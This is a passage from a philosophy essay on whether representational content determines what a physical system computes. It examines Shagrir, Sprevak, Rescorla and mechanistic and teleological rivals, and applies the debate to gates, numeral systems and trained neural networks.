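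Egan asked Shagrir, in private communication, why facts about classes should count as content. He gave two answers. The first is that these facts are about the represented objects, since they describe the mathematical structure of the domain that the states represent. Following the philosopher Gila Sher, he calls them "formal contents". The second is that these facts depend on content even if they aren't content themselves. If some of the states that used to represent green objects came to represent red ones, the classes would change, and so would the computation.

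The second answer is better because it doesn't depend on what we agree to call content. But it shows only that specific content is one possible source of the pattern "same, same, different". Anything else that sorted the three ranges the same way would select the same structure, including a later neuron that responds only to signals above 5 millivolts. So the argument still depends on ruling out other sources.

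The restriction to formal features also leaves the labels undetermined. The pattern "same, same, different" determines where to cut, but not which side of the cut is 1. As Dewhurst notes, Shagrir doesn't seem to consider flipping the labels in his 2001 paper. Shagrir does suggest in a footnote that an AND gate mirrors the intersection of two classes and an OR gate mirrors their union. But whatever lies outside the intersection of two classes lies in the union of their complements, so a gate whose high states mirror an intersection has low states that mirror a union. Facts about classes can therefore determine whether Shagrir's gate B is of the exclusive type or the AND type, but not whether an ordinary two-range gate computes AND or OR.

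### The master argument

*In defense of the semantic view of computation* calls a later version of this reasoning "the master argument", and Shagrir's 2022 book develops it. This version covers all physical systems, not only cognitive ones. It also weakens the claim that a theory takes only one structure into account, saying instead that a theory *might* use one structure in one context and a different one in another. Shagrir now allows that a theory may sometimes use more than one at once.

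The book also says more explicitly that physics determines which structures a system implements, and that content helps determine only which of those structures counts as the computation. So a system could implement many structures without representing anything, and the argument by itself doesn't show that such a system fails to compute. *In defense of the semantic view of computation* says that a system's computational identity is "truly" indeterminate when its internal states have no content. Shagrir believes that computing always involves representation, but he defends that claim with a separate argument.

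One new example is a gate with three signal ranges, low, middle and high, whose output is in the same range as its lower input. It computes AND whether we group the middle range with the low one as 0 or with the high one as 1. When both inputs are in the middle range, however, the first grouping describes the gate as taking 0 and 0 to 0, and the second as taking 1 and 1 to 1. A gate can thus compute the same function under two groupings even though the same physical inputs correspond to different lines of the function's table.

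Shagrir's main case in the book is a sensor that implements two structures. At first, its low and middle outputs represent apples and its high output represents oranges, which fits one of the structures. In new surroundings, the middle output represents oranges instead, which fits the other. Shagrir thinks we would say that the computation has changed. He considers the complaint that he has simply assumed that the sensor's states have content, and replies that both sides accept that the states of computing systems very often do. This reply is fair, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that the sensor performed both computations all along and so won't agree that anything computational changed when it moved.

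The book also claims that content *always* determines how physical states form computational types, even when a change of content makes no difference. The examples don't support a claim this strong. Suppose that the low and high outputs of Shagrir's gate A both represented apples and the middle output represented oranges. Grouping low with high gives no consistent table, so this content couldn't determine what the gate computes. At most, content selects among the groupings that the physics allows, so it can't determine the grouping when only one is possible.

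### Sprevak's argument

Sprevak's 2010 paper defends the stronger conclusion that no physical process counts as a computation unless it has representational content. He calls this the received view. To have such content, the process only needs to be about something. His claim concerns what makes a process one computation rather than another, so it is consistent with voltages causing everything that happens inside the machine.

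In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst divides Sprevak's case into three arguments. The first appeals to standard examples of computing. Alan Turing's imagined clerk, who follows rules with pencil and paper, turns some meaningful marks into others, and the signals in an electronic computer represent digits, text and pictures. Sprevak calls this evidence far from conclusive. Dewhurst adds that it may show that computers represent things, but not that they have to.

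The second argument compares machines made of different materials. A machine that takes electrical signals and one that takes marbles can perform the same calculation, which Sprevak explains by the signals and marbles representing the same things. An alternative explanation, which doesn't appeal to semantic content, is that a one-to-one relabelling turns one machine's input-output table into the other's.

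Sprevak then imagines two machines that differ only in their inputs and outputs. One processes chess moves and the other predicts the stock market. We want to say that they compute different functions, but also that they are in some sense equivalent. He thinks content explains both judgements, because the machines represent different things but we could easily interpret them as computing the same function. But an interpretation we could give is only a possible labelling. What the machines actually represent explains why we call them different, but not why we call them equivalent. Dewhurst accepts only the judgement that they are equivalent. In his view, the machines perform one computation, which we put to two uses.

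The third argument is that the same gate can be said to compute AND or OR, depending on which of its physical states represents true and which represents false. Sprevak concludes that we need at least minimal content to determine which function a gate computes.

Dewhurst grants the ambiguity but thinks that the gate still computes, because a voltage can be a digit without representing one. To get from the swap to "no computation without representation", Sprevak would also need the premise that whatever computes must compute one definite function. Dewhurst rejects this premise, and Shagrir seems to reject it too when he allows that a system whose states have no content may have a truly indeterminate computational identity. Without the premise, the strong conclusion depends mostly on the standard examples, which Sprevak doesn't consider decisive.

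Dewhurst also argues that Sprevak's view makes computation depend on observers. He borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine built for American quarters that also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size, shape and weight. Dewhurst says that which coin the machine's "coin accepted" state represents depends on things like which country the machine is in and which coin it usually receives, and he infers that it depends on an observer. But the machine would be in Panama, and full of Panamanian coins, whether or not anyone thought about it. The example therefore shows that content can depend on a system's surroundings, but not that it depends on anyone's point of view.

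### What two doors can't settle

Sprevak's argument also depends on a particular kind of content. Suppose that the threshold neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5 monitors two doors. Each input is 1 when its door is closed and 0 when it is open, so the output is 1 only when both doors are closed. Let us grant that all of these states are representations, and that an output of 1 represents that both doors are closed and an output of 0 that at least one is open.

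We now know what every state represents, but we can still describe the neuron in two ways. It computes AND if its states are about whether the doors are closed, and OR if they are about whether the doors are open. To choose between these descriptions, we would have to say that an activation of 1 means "true". We can't infer this from the facts about the doors, because a 0 that represents an open door is just as accurate as a 1 that represents a closed one.

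So the content that would settle the swap is mathematical, either a truth value or a digit. Shagrir also uses mathematical content in his 2022 book, where he explains why a gate would count as AND by supposing that the low and middle ranges represent the number zero and the high range represents the number one. Egan already includes mathematical content in her description of a computation, so even if Sprevak's swap succeeds, it doesn't show that what states represent in the world makes any difference to the computation.

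Shagrir now treats labelling and grouping as two levels at which a computation can be indeterminate. This distinction also shows that his argument and Sprevak's can each fail without the other. If we count isomorphic functions as one computation, AND and OR are the same, and Sprevak's swap no longer requires us to choose between them. Shagrir's argument still holds, because moving the threshold turns gate B from XOR into OR, and XOR and OR aren't isomorphic.

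If a system's finest grouping is its real one, or if later neurons determine where to divide the voltages, Shagrir's argument fails, but the argument from swapping the labels 0 and 1 still works. A gate with only two voltage ranges has no finer grouping, and later neurons respond to its voltages in the same way whichever range we call 1. To escape both arguments without appealing to content, someone would need a view that addresses both grouping and labelling, for example that the computation is whatever all labellings of the finest grouping have in common. This view is consistent, but it shares a problem with the simpler finest-grouping view, since systems with slightly different numbers of stable states would never perform the same computation.

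### When would a hidden unit be an AND?

The ReLU neuron from the earlier example adds two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 0, 1 or 2. Suppose it is a hidden unit in a network that sorts photographs, meaning that it sits between the network's inputs and its outputs. One of the neuron's inputs is 1 when a picture contains pointed ears, and the other is 1 when it contains whiskers.

If we take higher activations to be 1, then on Shagrir's account the neuron computes AND if its outputs of 0 and 1 have the same content and its output of 2 has a different one. For example, 0 and 1 might both represent "no cat" and 2 represent "cat". The neuron would still compute AND if these contents were "no fox" and "fox" instead. It computes OR if 1 and 2 share a content that 0 lacks, such as "animal".

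It is much harder to say what would make an output of 1 represent "no cat". Correlation, which Shagrir relies on in his examples, doesn't help. An output of 2 correlates perfectly with pictures that have both features, which fits AND, but an output of 1 or more correlates perfectly with pictures that have at least one, which fits OR. Any grouping of the outputs correlates perfectly with some class of pictures, namely those that produce the outputs in that group.

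We could insist on a more natural class, such as cats. Suppose cats appear in 95% of the pictures that produce a 2, 40% of those that produce a 1, and 1% of those that produce a 0. The three outputs then provide different amounts of evidence about cats. If that gives them three different contents, the neuron computes neither AND nor OR. If we want only two contents, we again have to choose a threshold for what percentage is high enough.

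A theory that bases content on what training selected for might do better, but training adjusts weights in response to the whole graded output, so we would need further evidence that it selected this neuron for distinguishing between two cases.

### Does the argument go in a circle?

On some theories of content, what a state represents depends on its role in a computation. These theories are circular if the computation also depends on what the state represents. Shagrir recognized this problem in 2001 and concluded that, if his argument is right, we can't define content by a state's computational role inside the system, though we can still define it partly by causal relations to objects in the world.

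In his 2022 book, Shagrir answers a broader version of the objection from Gualtiero Piccinini. Many philosophers hope to explain representation naturalistically, that is, without assuming anything mental or semantic, and some appeal to computation to do it. Piccinini argues that such theories become circular if computation itself depends on content. Shagrir replies that a theory can be both computational and naturalistic as long as it also explains the content of the computational states in non-semantic terms. He thinks the mistake is to assume that these theories can use computation without having to explain it naturalistically themselves. His reply protects the semantic view from contradiction, but it makes the view depend on finding a suitable theory of content.

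Such a theory is fairly easy to find for the inputs and outputs of a trained network, because engineers and users decide what those represent. It is harder to find for the hidden units. Shagrir acknowledges that two structures can agree on all inputs and outputs and differ only inside, for example when a physical state counts as one internal state in the first structure and as two in the second. He would choose between them by asking whether that physical state has one content or two.

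In interpretability research, researchers usually know a network's overall function already, and many algorithms fit the network. On Geiger and colleagues' account, an internal variable gets its content partly from how the algorithm uses it. We need to know the algorithm before we can work out that content, so we can't use the content to choose the algorithm.

We could instead base a hidden unit's content on its causal role, which consists of what raises its activation and how that activation affects later neurons. These facts hold before anyone groups or labels anything, so this account isn't circular. But if they are enough to group outputs of 0 and 1 together, calling the result a shared content adds nothing. Shagrir would answer that content explained in causal terms is still content. That is true, but a philosopher who thinks that wiring alone determines the function could accept it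 and disagree with him only about whether to use the word "content".

The semantic view of a hidden unit is distinctive only if the unit's content comes from something other than the unit's computational role and involves more than the unit's effects inside the network. The obvious candidates are links to objects in the world and a history of selection. If a unit has no such content, Shagrir's position implies that there may be no fact about whether it computes AND or OR.

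## Rescorla's argument from identical machines that use different numerals

Michael Rescorla also concludes that what a machine computes depends on semantic content, but only for some computations. He starts from programs whose instructions mention numbers, rather than from gates that fit several functions, and asks what a machine has to do to carry out those instructions. In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), he argues that a machine's causal organization doesn't always determine what it computes, and that its relations to the society around it can help determine this.

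### Mirroring a program's structure

Rescorla argues against structuralism about implementation, the view that a physical system implements a computation if its causal organization mirrors the computation's formal structure. David Chalmers's standard definition requires a way of grouping the system's physical states into types that match the computation's formal states one to one. Whenever the computation goes from one formal state to another, the system must have a causal tendency to go from the first matching type to the second. It doesn't matter what the states are made of or what they represent. Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction account of implementation is a successor to this idea.

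Some structuralists add that the inputs and outputs must be of the right kind. For example, a vending machine must accept coins and release drinks. Rescorla calls this view bounded structuralism.

### Euclid's algorithm in two bases

The following year, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla worked through a program that uses Euclid's method to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The program comes from a computer science textbook by Harold Abelson and colleagues. The machine has three memory locations, or registers, called a, b and t. If b contains 0, the machine stops and the answer is in a. Otherwise it divides a by b, puts the remainder in t, copies b into a, copies t into b, and starts again.

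Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines. R10 belongs to a society that counts in base ten, and R13 to one that counts in base thirteen, where the second digit from the right counts thirteens and the third counts 169s. The numeral "115" therefore names 115 for R10's owners and 187 for R13's. Rescorla describes the first step of a run that starts with "115" and "20", and the table continues the run to the end.

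| a and b | Numeral put in t | Read in base ten | Read in base thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "115", "20" | "15" | 115 ÷ 20 leaves 15 | 187 ÷ 26 leaves 5, but "15" names 18 |
| "20", "15" | "5" | 20 ÷ 15 leaves 5 | 26 ÷ 18 leaves 8, but "5" names 5 |
| "15", "5" | "0" | 15 ÷ 5 leaves 0 | 18 ÷ 5 leaves 3, but "0" names 0 |

Both machines stop with "5" in register a. Five is the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, but the greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1, so R13's answer is wrong. R13 also got every remainder wrong along the way.

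The machines are physical duplicates, so they have the same causal organization, and a structuralist has to say that either both implement Euclid's program or neither does. Rescorla says that only R10 implements it, because the program requires a machine to find remainders and R13 doesn't find them.

The case is a little odd because people who count in base thirteen need three extra digits, for ten, eleven and twelve, and R13, as a copy of R10, can't print them. It would probably be of little use to its owners. But the argument requires only that R13's numerals name the numbers Rescorla says they do, and even a useless calculator can display meaningful numerals.

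### Doing what the instructions require

Rescorla's positive theory is that a system implements a computational model, such as a program or a table of states, when the model accurately describes the system. He calls this descriptivism. To make it exact, he rewrites each model as four items:

⟨S, I, δ, s₀⟩

S is the set of possible states, I is the set of inputs, δ gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and s₀ is the starting state, if there is one. A system implements the model if it can be in each state and receive each input, starts in s₀ unless something interferes, and would go to δ(s, i) whenever it was in state s and received input i.

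A structuralist could accept nearly all of this but would disagree with Rescorla about what can belong to S. For Chalmers, a formal state is just a position in a pattern. Rescorla also allows particular conditions, such as being on the first floor with the door open, or storing a numeral that names the number 2.

He illustrates the difference with a story about an architect who orders a lift. Her model has four buttons and four states, one for each combination of two floors and an open or closed door. The engineer delivers a box that never moves. A red light inside it goes on or off exactly when the model requires a change of floor. When she complains, he replies that the box has the same causal structure as her model, and she fires him.

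The lift example doesn't depend on what the lift's states represent, because being on the first floor is a location and isn't about anything. So Rescorla's objection to structuralism is more general than the semantic view, and content is only one of the things a pattern of causes can leave out.

Rescorla also thinks that a model describes nothing until people use it to describe something. The signs in a program's text are instructions only because of the practice of computer scientists. He compares the program to a recipe, where "add salt" means what it does because of how people use English, but whether a cook added salt is an objective matter. So in the numeral case, the practice of computer scientists determines that the program's instructions are to compute a remainder, and the practice of the machine's owners determines which number "15" names.

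### A network that adds decimal numerals

Suppose someone trains a network to add numbers written as strings of decimal digits. Given "7" and "5", it returns "12", which names twelve in base ten, so the sum is right. In base thirteen, "7" and "5" still name seven and five, but "12" names fifteen, so the sum is wrong.

The error follows a rule. When the digits in a column add up to ten or more, the network writes down what is left after subtracting ten and carries 1 to the next column. In base thirteen that 1 is worth thirteen of the units it replaces, not ten, so each carry makes the result too large. If the inputs name A and B in base thirteen, the output names

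A + B + 3 × (the sum of 13ⁱ over every column i that produces a carry)

where the rightmost column is column 0. For example, the network turns "58" and "67" into "125". In base thirteen these strings name 73, 85 and 200. The correct sum is 158, and the two carries add 3 × (1 + 13), or 42.

When there is no carry, the answer is correct on both readings. There is no carry for 55 of the 100 pairs of single digits, but for only about a sixth of the pairs of three-digit strings. A base-thirteen community would find that the network often gets small sums right and usually gets large ones wrong.

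Both readings of the AND/OR gate give a familiar function, and it is hard to see why either should be the real one. Here one reading gives addition and the other gives a formula that nobody has a use for, which makes Rescorla's verdict more intuitive than the corresponding verdict about a gate. It also suggests that we could avoid appealing to content by choosing whichever reading gives the simplest function.

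But that rule wouldn't always give one answer. Like the box that adds logarithms, the network multiplies if each string we read as n names 2^n instead. The rule also leaves out what the strings mean to the people who use them, so the simplest reading would be wrong for a community that writes in base thirteen.

Rescorla doesn't apply his argument to neural networks. In *From Ockham to Turing*, he sets them aside and discusses only Turing machines and similar models. To extend his theory to the adding network, we need to say which instructions the network follows. One candidate is the set of multiplications and additions that turn activations into other activations. The numbers in these instructions are weights and activations, not the seven and five that the input strings name. If both communities read the chip's internal code in the same way, the network follows these instructions in both.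 The other candidate is the single instruction "add the two numbers that the strings name", which the network follows only in the base-ten community. Both descriptions can be accurate, so the network implements two models in the base-ten community but only the first in the base-thirteen community.

### One computation with two uses?

Many philosophers would say that R10 and R13 perform the same computation on strings of digits and that their owners just use it differently. Shapiro (2017), in *Computing with numbers and other non-syntactic things*, replies to Rescorla along these lines, arguing that computing directly makes sense only with things like strings and that computing with numbers goes through a notation. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Computation without Representation* defends the more general claim that we can interpret computations but the interpretation plays no part in individuating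 them. On this view, "add 1" is shorthand for "replace each decimal numeral with the next one".

Rescorla answers that these two instructions classify machines differently. A decimal machine and a binary machine can both follow "add 1", because it doesn't mention any notation, but only the decimal machine can follow the instruction about decimal numerals. Rewriting every program in terms of numerals would mean revising many of the models that computer scientists use, and he thinks anyone who proposes this needs an excellent argument.

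A structuralist can explain what the decimal and binary machines have in common without this rewriting. If we pair "2" with "10", "3" with "11" and so on, the two machines' tables match, so they have the same structure. But R13 also has that structure, since it is a duplicate of the decimal machine. Rescorla counts only the decimal and binary machines as alike, whereas the structuralist includes R13 too. They disagree about whether R13 carries out the program but its owners misread it, or doesn't carry out the program at all.

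Ordinary processors provide a more realistic version of the case. An eight-bit adder given 11111111 and 00000001 returns 00000000, because it has no room for the final carry. Under the code for positive whole numbers, the inputs are 255 and 1, and 0 is wrong as ordinary addition. Under the usual code for numbers that can be negative, the inputs are −1 and 1, and 0 is right. Processors commonly use one "add" instruction for both codes, which suggests that their designers distinguish operations by what happens to the bits. Programming languages often make the programmer declare which kind of number a variable holds, which suggests that operations are distinguished by the numbers involved.

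So the practice of computing, which is Rescorla's main evidence, seems to support both sides. He is willing to grant that "implementation" sometimes refers to the structuralist's relation and sometimes to his own, and insists only that his is important too. That concession lets structuralists keep all of their theory except the claim that it covers every program.

### Tasks and instructions

Someone might also object that "addition" names a task, like "keeping the accounts", and that a computation is one way of doing a task. R10 and R13 would then perform the same computation, which accomplishes the task in one society but not in the other.

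Rescorla can reply that numbers occur in the program's individual steps as well as in the description of its purpose. Each round requires a remainder, and R13 fails to produce one three times in a row. He also considers the related complaint that the floors in the lift model are only a heuristic gloss on a formal structure. He answers that engineers can't ignore the difference between a lift and a box with a light in it, even if mathematicians can.

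These answers work better for Euclid's program than for the trained network. Nobody programmed the network with an instruction to add, and "it adds" describes only the relation between its inputs and outputs. If an analysis found steps inside the network for units, tens and carries, the same question would apply to each step, because a carry can be a step in arithmetic or a rule about which digit to write next.

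### Do programs really mention numbers?

The argument depends on the premise that Euclid's program is about numbers, not numerals. Rescorla supports this premise by quoting computer scientists. The textbook describes an instruction that computes a remainder and stores it in register t. The first published register machine, from 1961, had the instruction "add 1 to the number in register n".

This is decent evidence, but people often say "number" when they mean "numeral", as in "write a number down". Strictly speaking, a register can contain only a numeral, so the 1961 instruction already conflates the two. Its inventors weren't trying to choose between theories of implementation.

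In 2007, Rescorla wrote in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* that Turing machines manipulate syntactic items, which we have to correlate with numbers before we can say which function on numbers a machine computes. In his later *From Ockham to Turing*, he defends the premise in another way, arguing that Turing's theory doesn't require us to individuate symbols by shape alone. A symbol could have its meaning essentially, so that "15" on R10 and "15" on R13 were different symbols that looked the same. The machines then wouldn't share even a computation on symbols. But this shows only that Turing's theory permits us to individuate symbols by content. It also permits us to individuate them by shape, in which case R10 and R13 perform the same computation on symbols.

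### Computations that need no content

Rescorla rejects the claim that everything that computes must represent something. Besides the lift, his counterexamples include a machine that cycles through a fixed series of abstract states forever, and a vending machine that takes 5 or 10 cents and gives out a drink and change. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that structuralism is right about the cycling machine, and he accepts bounded structuralism about the vending machine.

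He makes the same concession about digital circuits. He says the logic gates that control a lift plausibly have no states beyond those defined by their interactions with one another and with the circuit's inputs and outputs. His argument therefore doesn't support Sprevak's argument about the gate that computes AND or OR. If the model of a circuit is specified without truth values, the circuit can implement it without representing any.

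Rescorla also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the computational theory of mind, which he revised in December 2024. There he presents the position as one of several and calls it content-involving computationalism. Its supporters usually hold only that some important computational descriptions involve content. Rescorla gives the example of a simple Turing machine that manipulates symbols individuated by their shapes, which can be described without mentioning content.

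Rescorla acknowledges that if the standard models in logic and computer science were purely non-semantic, that would be "a major and perhaps decisive blow" to his position. He replies that these models arguably allow symbols to be individuated either semantically or non-semantically. This is more cautious than his 2014 claim that some of the models require content.

The encyclopedia entry also notes that psychologists describe the visual system as computing an object's size from retinal stimulation and an estimate of the object's depth. Sizes and depths are specific content, whereas the numeral case, like Sprevak's swap, involves only mathematical content, which Egan already accepts. But Rescorla's evidence that sizes and depths belong to the computation is again the way scientists describe it, and Egan can reply that this part of the description is a gloss.

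## Fixing the function without content

Philosophers who reject the semantic view still have to address a gate that fits both AND and OR. Some deny that a theory of computation must specify which of the two the gate computes. Others agree that it must, but think that the wiring around the gate, the purpose it serves or the aims of the people who study it can determine the function without content.

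### Physical behaviour alone

Dewhurst argues that the table of voltages is enough to identify a gate's computation, even if nothing settles whether it is an AND gate. He starts from the mechanistic account of computation, which explains a computing system by its parts and how they work together. The parts are digits and the processors that turn digits into other digits. We identify each kind of digit by what processors do with it, and each kind of processor by what it does to digits. None of this mentions truth values, which Dewhurst considers an advantage because a theory of the mind can then use computation to explain representation without being circular.

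The drawback is that, as he admits, perhaps no two machines ever perform the same computation. Fresco points out that this would apply even to two AND gates in one phone, made from the same materials to the same design, because their voltage ranges will differ slightly. Similarly, a company that ran one trained network's weights on two chips would be running two different computations, even if the chips always gave the same answers.

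Dewhurst suggests we could let experts say which physical properties matter, as heart specialists do when they treat two people's circulatory systems as alike, or accept the conclusion. He also says that the properties that count are those the processors can detect. This seems more promising because it gives us a reason to ignore the difference between 4.2 and 4.7 volts when a gate responds to both in the same way.

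### Counting digits instead of measuring them

Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, argue that Dewhurst concedes too much. They compare two systems by how many kinds of digit each has, how many processing units it has, and how its output digits depend on its input digits. A gate whose low range starts at 0.1 volts and one whose low range starts at 0.11 volts can match on all three points, and so can an electrical gate and a hydraulic one. Their real example is the IBM 709 and the IBM 7090, early computers that shared the same logic diagrams although one used vacuum tubes and the other used transistors. The tubes and transistors were not interchangeable, but Fresco and Miłkowski think it is enough that suitable converters could carry signals from one medium to the other.

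The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo similarly holds that a digit is a class of physical states that all lead the device to behave in the same way. Fresco explains that, on this view, a gate that works with 1–3 and 4–6 volts performs the same computation as one that works with 2–4 and 5–7 volts. Both proposals still allow different machines to compute the same thing, but neither settles whether the gate computes AND or OR.

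The hydraulic comparison has a problem, though. Suppose one water-powered gate gives high pressure only when both inputs are high, and another gives low pressure only when both are low. An electrical gate that gives high voltage only when both inputs are high matches the first water gate if we pair high voltage with high pressure. It matches the second if we pair high voltage with low pressure. If the electrical gate performs the same computation as each water gate, the two water gates must perform the same computation as each other. Yet an engineer who found both in one machine could easily tell them apart, and Fresco and Miłkowski want that difference to count as a difference in computation.

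Fresco and Miłkowski could accept that the two water gates are equivalent, which would return them to the view that isomorphic functions are one computation. Or they could say which pressure corresponds to which voltage, but their three criteria don't determine this. Their description of the matching hydraulic gate requires its inputs and outputs to correspond to conjunction, which already assumes a labelling.

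Fresco objects to Coelho Mollo's version on two grounds. First, we can group the voltages only after we know which behaviour we want to explain, and "a high output only when both inputs pass a threshold" is just another way of describing AND. Second, scientists explain a locust's escape by saying that one of its neurons multiplies, but if the choice between multiplying and adding is no part of a system's computational identity, this explanation isn't strictly about what the neuron computes. Coelho Mollo can reply that the explanation adds a mathematical model to a computation we have already identified. This reply is consistent, but it excludes from the computation much of what people want to know when they ask what a circuit computes.

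### The immediate surroundings

Piccinini also thinks that labels are not part of the problem. He calls relabelling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver", since it doesn't change how a system works or what it can do. He accepts that a theory must find the right grouping of physical states, and he allows a system's surroundings to help determine that grouping, but only as far out as an animal's sense organs and muscles or a machine's input and output devices.

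Shagrir answered with the example of the gate whose arm has three levels of movement, where it is also ambiguous which function the gate and arm compute together. Piccinini holds that computing systems usually perform their maximal task, the one that uses all their distinct inputs and outputs. On that view, the gate and its arm compute a three-valued function.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation*, reply that real systems often do less than they could. The arithmetic unit in a processor has extra inputs for selecting among its operations, so in many uses it doesn't perform its maximal task. Evolution doesn't guarantee an economical design either. There are many similar cases among trained networks. Suppose a network can sort photographs into a thousand categories, but someone uses it only to tell cats from dogs. Its maximal task is still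 the thousand-way sorting, although all it contributes in that use is the distinction between cats and dogs.

### Looking beyond the body

Fresco proposed looking past the sense organs and muscles into the environment for what fixes the function. He imagined a brain circuit that two kinds of rodent share. It receives a hunger signal and a visual signal that something edible is near, and a strong output starts a search for food. In the hopping mouse, the search starts only when both signals are strong, so the circuit computes AND. In the golden hamster, which hoards food, either signal is enough, so the circuit computes OR.

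The example doesn't quite work, because the same two signals start a search in one animal and not in the other. Either the two circuits behave differently or the motor systems that receive their output have different thresholds, and we could find either difference inside the animals.

The later example in *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* avoids this problem by keeping the behaviour the same. An imaginary plankton has two light receptors, each of which registers no light, dim light or bright light. The animal drifts, moves sideways or rises, and we can group these movements in two ways.

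| Light at the two receptors | Movement | If only rising counts as 1 | If any active movement counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none at either | drifts | 0 | 0 |
| bright at both | rises | 1 | 1 |
| any other combination | moves sideways | 0 | 1 |

The third column gives AND if we count only bright light as an input of 1, and the fourth gives OR if we count both dim and bright light as 1. The receptors and movements are the same in both descriptions, so appealing to the circuit's immediate surroundings, as Piccinini does, doesn't help us choose between them.

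Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal to a part's teleological function, or what it is for, and specifically to its distal function, which concerns effects far from the part. The heart's most proximal function is to expand and contract. More distally it pumps blood, and more distally still it delivers oxygen. If the plankton's light system helps it find food near the surface, the relevant effect is rising, and the system computes AND. If the system helps the plankton get away from competitors in crowded water, any active movement will do, and the system computes OR. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf would consult such facts only as a last resort, after looking inside the system and then at its immediate surroundings.

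The food case is less clear than it looks, because Fresco, Artiga and Wolf say that the sideways movement in dim light is part of a random exploration. Exploring, unlike drifting, seems to be a way of finding food, so even a hungry plankton would benefit from three different movements. They could fix this by changing the example, but the appeal to purposes will often face the same problem in real animals, because an intermediate response usually has some value of its own.

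They also set the choice of labels aside. After grouping the plankton's states, we can still swap the labels 0 and 1, so "rises only if both receptors register bright light" becomes "fails to rise if at least one doesn't". The purpose of finding food fits both descriptions. Someone who counts AND and OR as one computation will say that the plankton computes the same thing in both settings, although Fresco, Artiga and Wolf note that a similar example could contrast OR with XOR.

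Their account makes computation depend heavily on context. Suppose a downstream part of the plankton uses the light system's output as an AND. Half the population then moves to another continent, where that part still helps the animals survive but no longer uses the light system's output. On this account, the light system computes AND in the plankton that stayed and nothing in those that moved, although no physical part of it has changed.

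### Is purpose just content?

Shagrir's side can reply that if distal functions, which involve the environment, determine the computation, perhaps content does too. Teleosemantics, the most popular naturalistic theory of representation, bases what a state represents on such functions.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf answer that a function isn't enough for representation. Hearts, wings and legs have functions but don't represent anything. Most versions of teleosemantics add a condition. Kim Sterelny requires a system to track one distant thing by several cues, such as sight and smell. Peter Schulte requires constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the stimulation changes, as when a seed looks the same size from near and far. The plankton's function of rising towards food involves neither. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf add that their view is compatible with the semantic view but removes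 one of the main reasons for holding it.

The answer depends on which theory of representation is right, as Fresco acknowledges in discussing his rodents. On a liberal theory like Ruth Millikan's, a state can represent food just because the parts that use it work normally when food is there. The rodents' circuit would then represent the presence of food, so it would have content as well as a function. It still wouldn't follow that content fixes which function the circuit computes, because on such a theory the content depends on the function.

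### Choosing a description for a purpose

Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that a physical system computes a function only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's states and assigns mathematical values to the groups. He doesn't look for one kind of fact that settles the function in every case. He draws an analogy with the logician Gottlob Frege's example of a pile of playing cards, which has no number until we say what to count, because it may be one pack and also 52 cards. Nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial or that the pile must represent something. Similarly, once we choose a labelling scheme, we can measure whether a gate computes AND under it.

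The choice needn't be arbitrary. Engineers design modern circuits to settle near 0 volts or near 2 or 3 volts, and other ways of grouping the voltages would generally give unreliable or useless descriptions. Which range to call 1 is more a matter of convention, and some early electronic computers reversed today's assignment. For brains, Curtis-Trudel expects known anatomy and behaviour to narrow the groupings, while familiarity or mathematical elegance may decide among the labels. He places Paul Schweizer, who defended a "normative mapping account" in 2019, among the philosophers who restrict computational descriptions on pragmatic grounds.

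Curtis-Trudel also distinguishes a labelling scheme from content. The scheme is a tool we use to describe the system, and using one doesn't imply that the system itself represents anything.

This approach has trouble accounting for mistakes. A network that gets one product wrong still computes some function perfectly, like the network that treated one pair of different items as the same. To call the wrong product an error, we need a fact about what the network is supposed to do, which the scheme doesn't include. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, argues more generally that accounts based on explanatory perspectives either collapse into accounts without perspectives or end up implausible. For the network, a good reason to prefer one scheme would come either from facts about the network's purpose, which could then fix the function on their own, or from our own convenience.

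### What surrounds a trained circuit

For a circuit inside a trained network, several things could serve as the equivalent of the plankton's environment. The nearest is the rest of the network, but later layers can only help group activations, not label them.

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. It might seem to define the task, but in a network that picks one of several output units it is usually

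L = −log p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct unit. Its value depends on which unit is correct for each example and not on what that unit stands for. A network whose single output is itself a number works differently. If the loss is the squared distance between the output and a target, a target of 2 and a target of 1 push the weights in different directions, so relabelling the answers changes the training.

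The remaining candidates are the training data, the designers' intentions and whatever connects the finished system's inputs and outputs to the world. The data look especially promising, because training plausibly gives a circuit a purpose. Fresco suggests that trial-and-error learning can give things functions much as natural selection does, and training similarly keeps what works and changes the rest.

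### Two tasks, one training run

The modular networks are a test of these candidates. If one team trains a network to multiply modulo 5 and another trains one to add modulo 4, with matching units, starting weights and order of examples, the two networks end up the same.

The reason is that the two teams' software turns corresponding examples into the same active input units and the same correct output unit. Each step of ordinary training then follows the rule

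wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · gₜ

Here wₜ is the full set of weights after t steps, η is a fixed step size, and gₜ is the gradient, which shows how the loss on the current batch of examples changes as each weight changes. The gradient depends only on the current weights and the batch. The two networks have the same weights at the start and receive the same batch, so they have the same gradient and the same weights after one step. The same reasoning applies to the next step and to every one after it. (If the software makes random choices during training, both teams must also use the same random numbers.)

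The networks therefore have identical internal histories. If each team holds out the corresponding four of its 16 examples for testing, the networks make the same mistakes on them. The networks differ only in where their examples came from and in what people do with the results.

This refutes any account on which the weights, the loss and the training record together determine whether a network multiplies or adds. Training gives a circuit a history of selection, but the selection was for a pairing of units. An account based on purpose has to include what produced the training examples, such as the program that multiplied in one laboratory and the one that added in the other.

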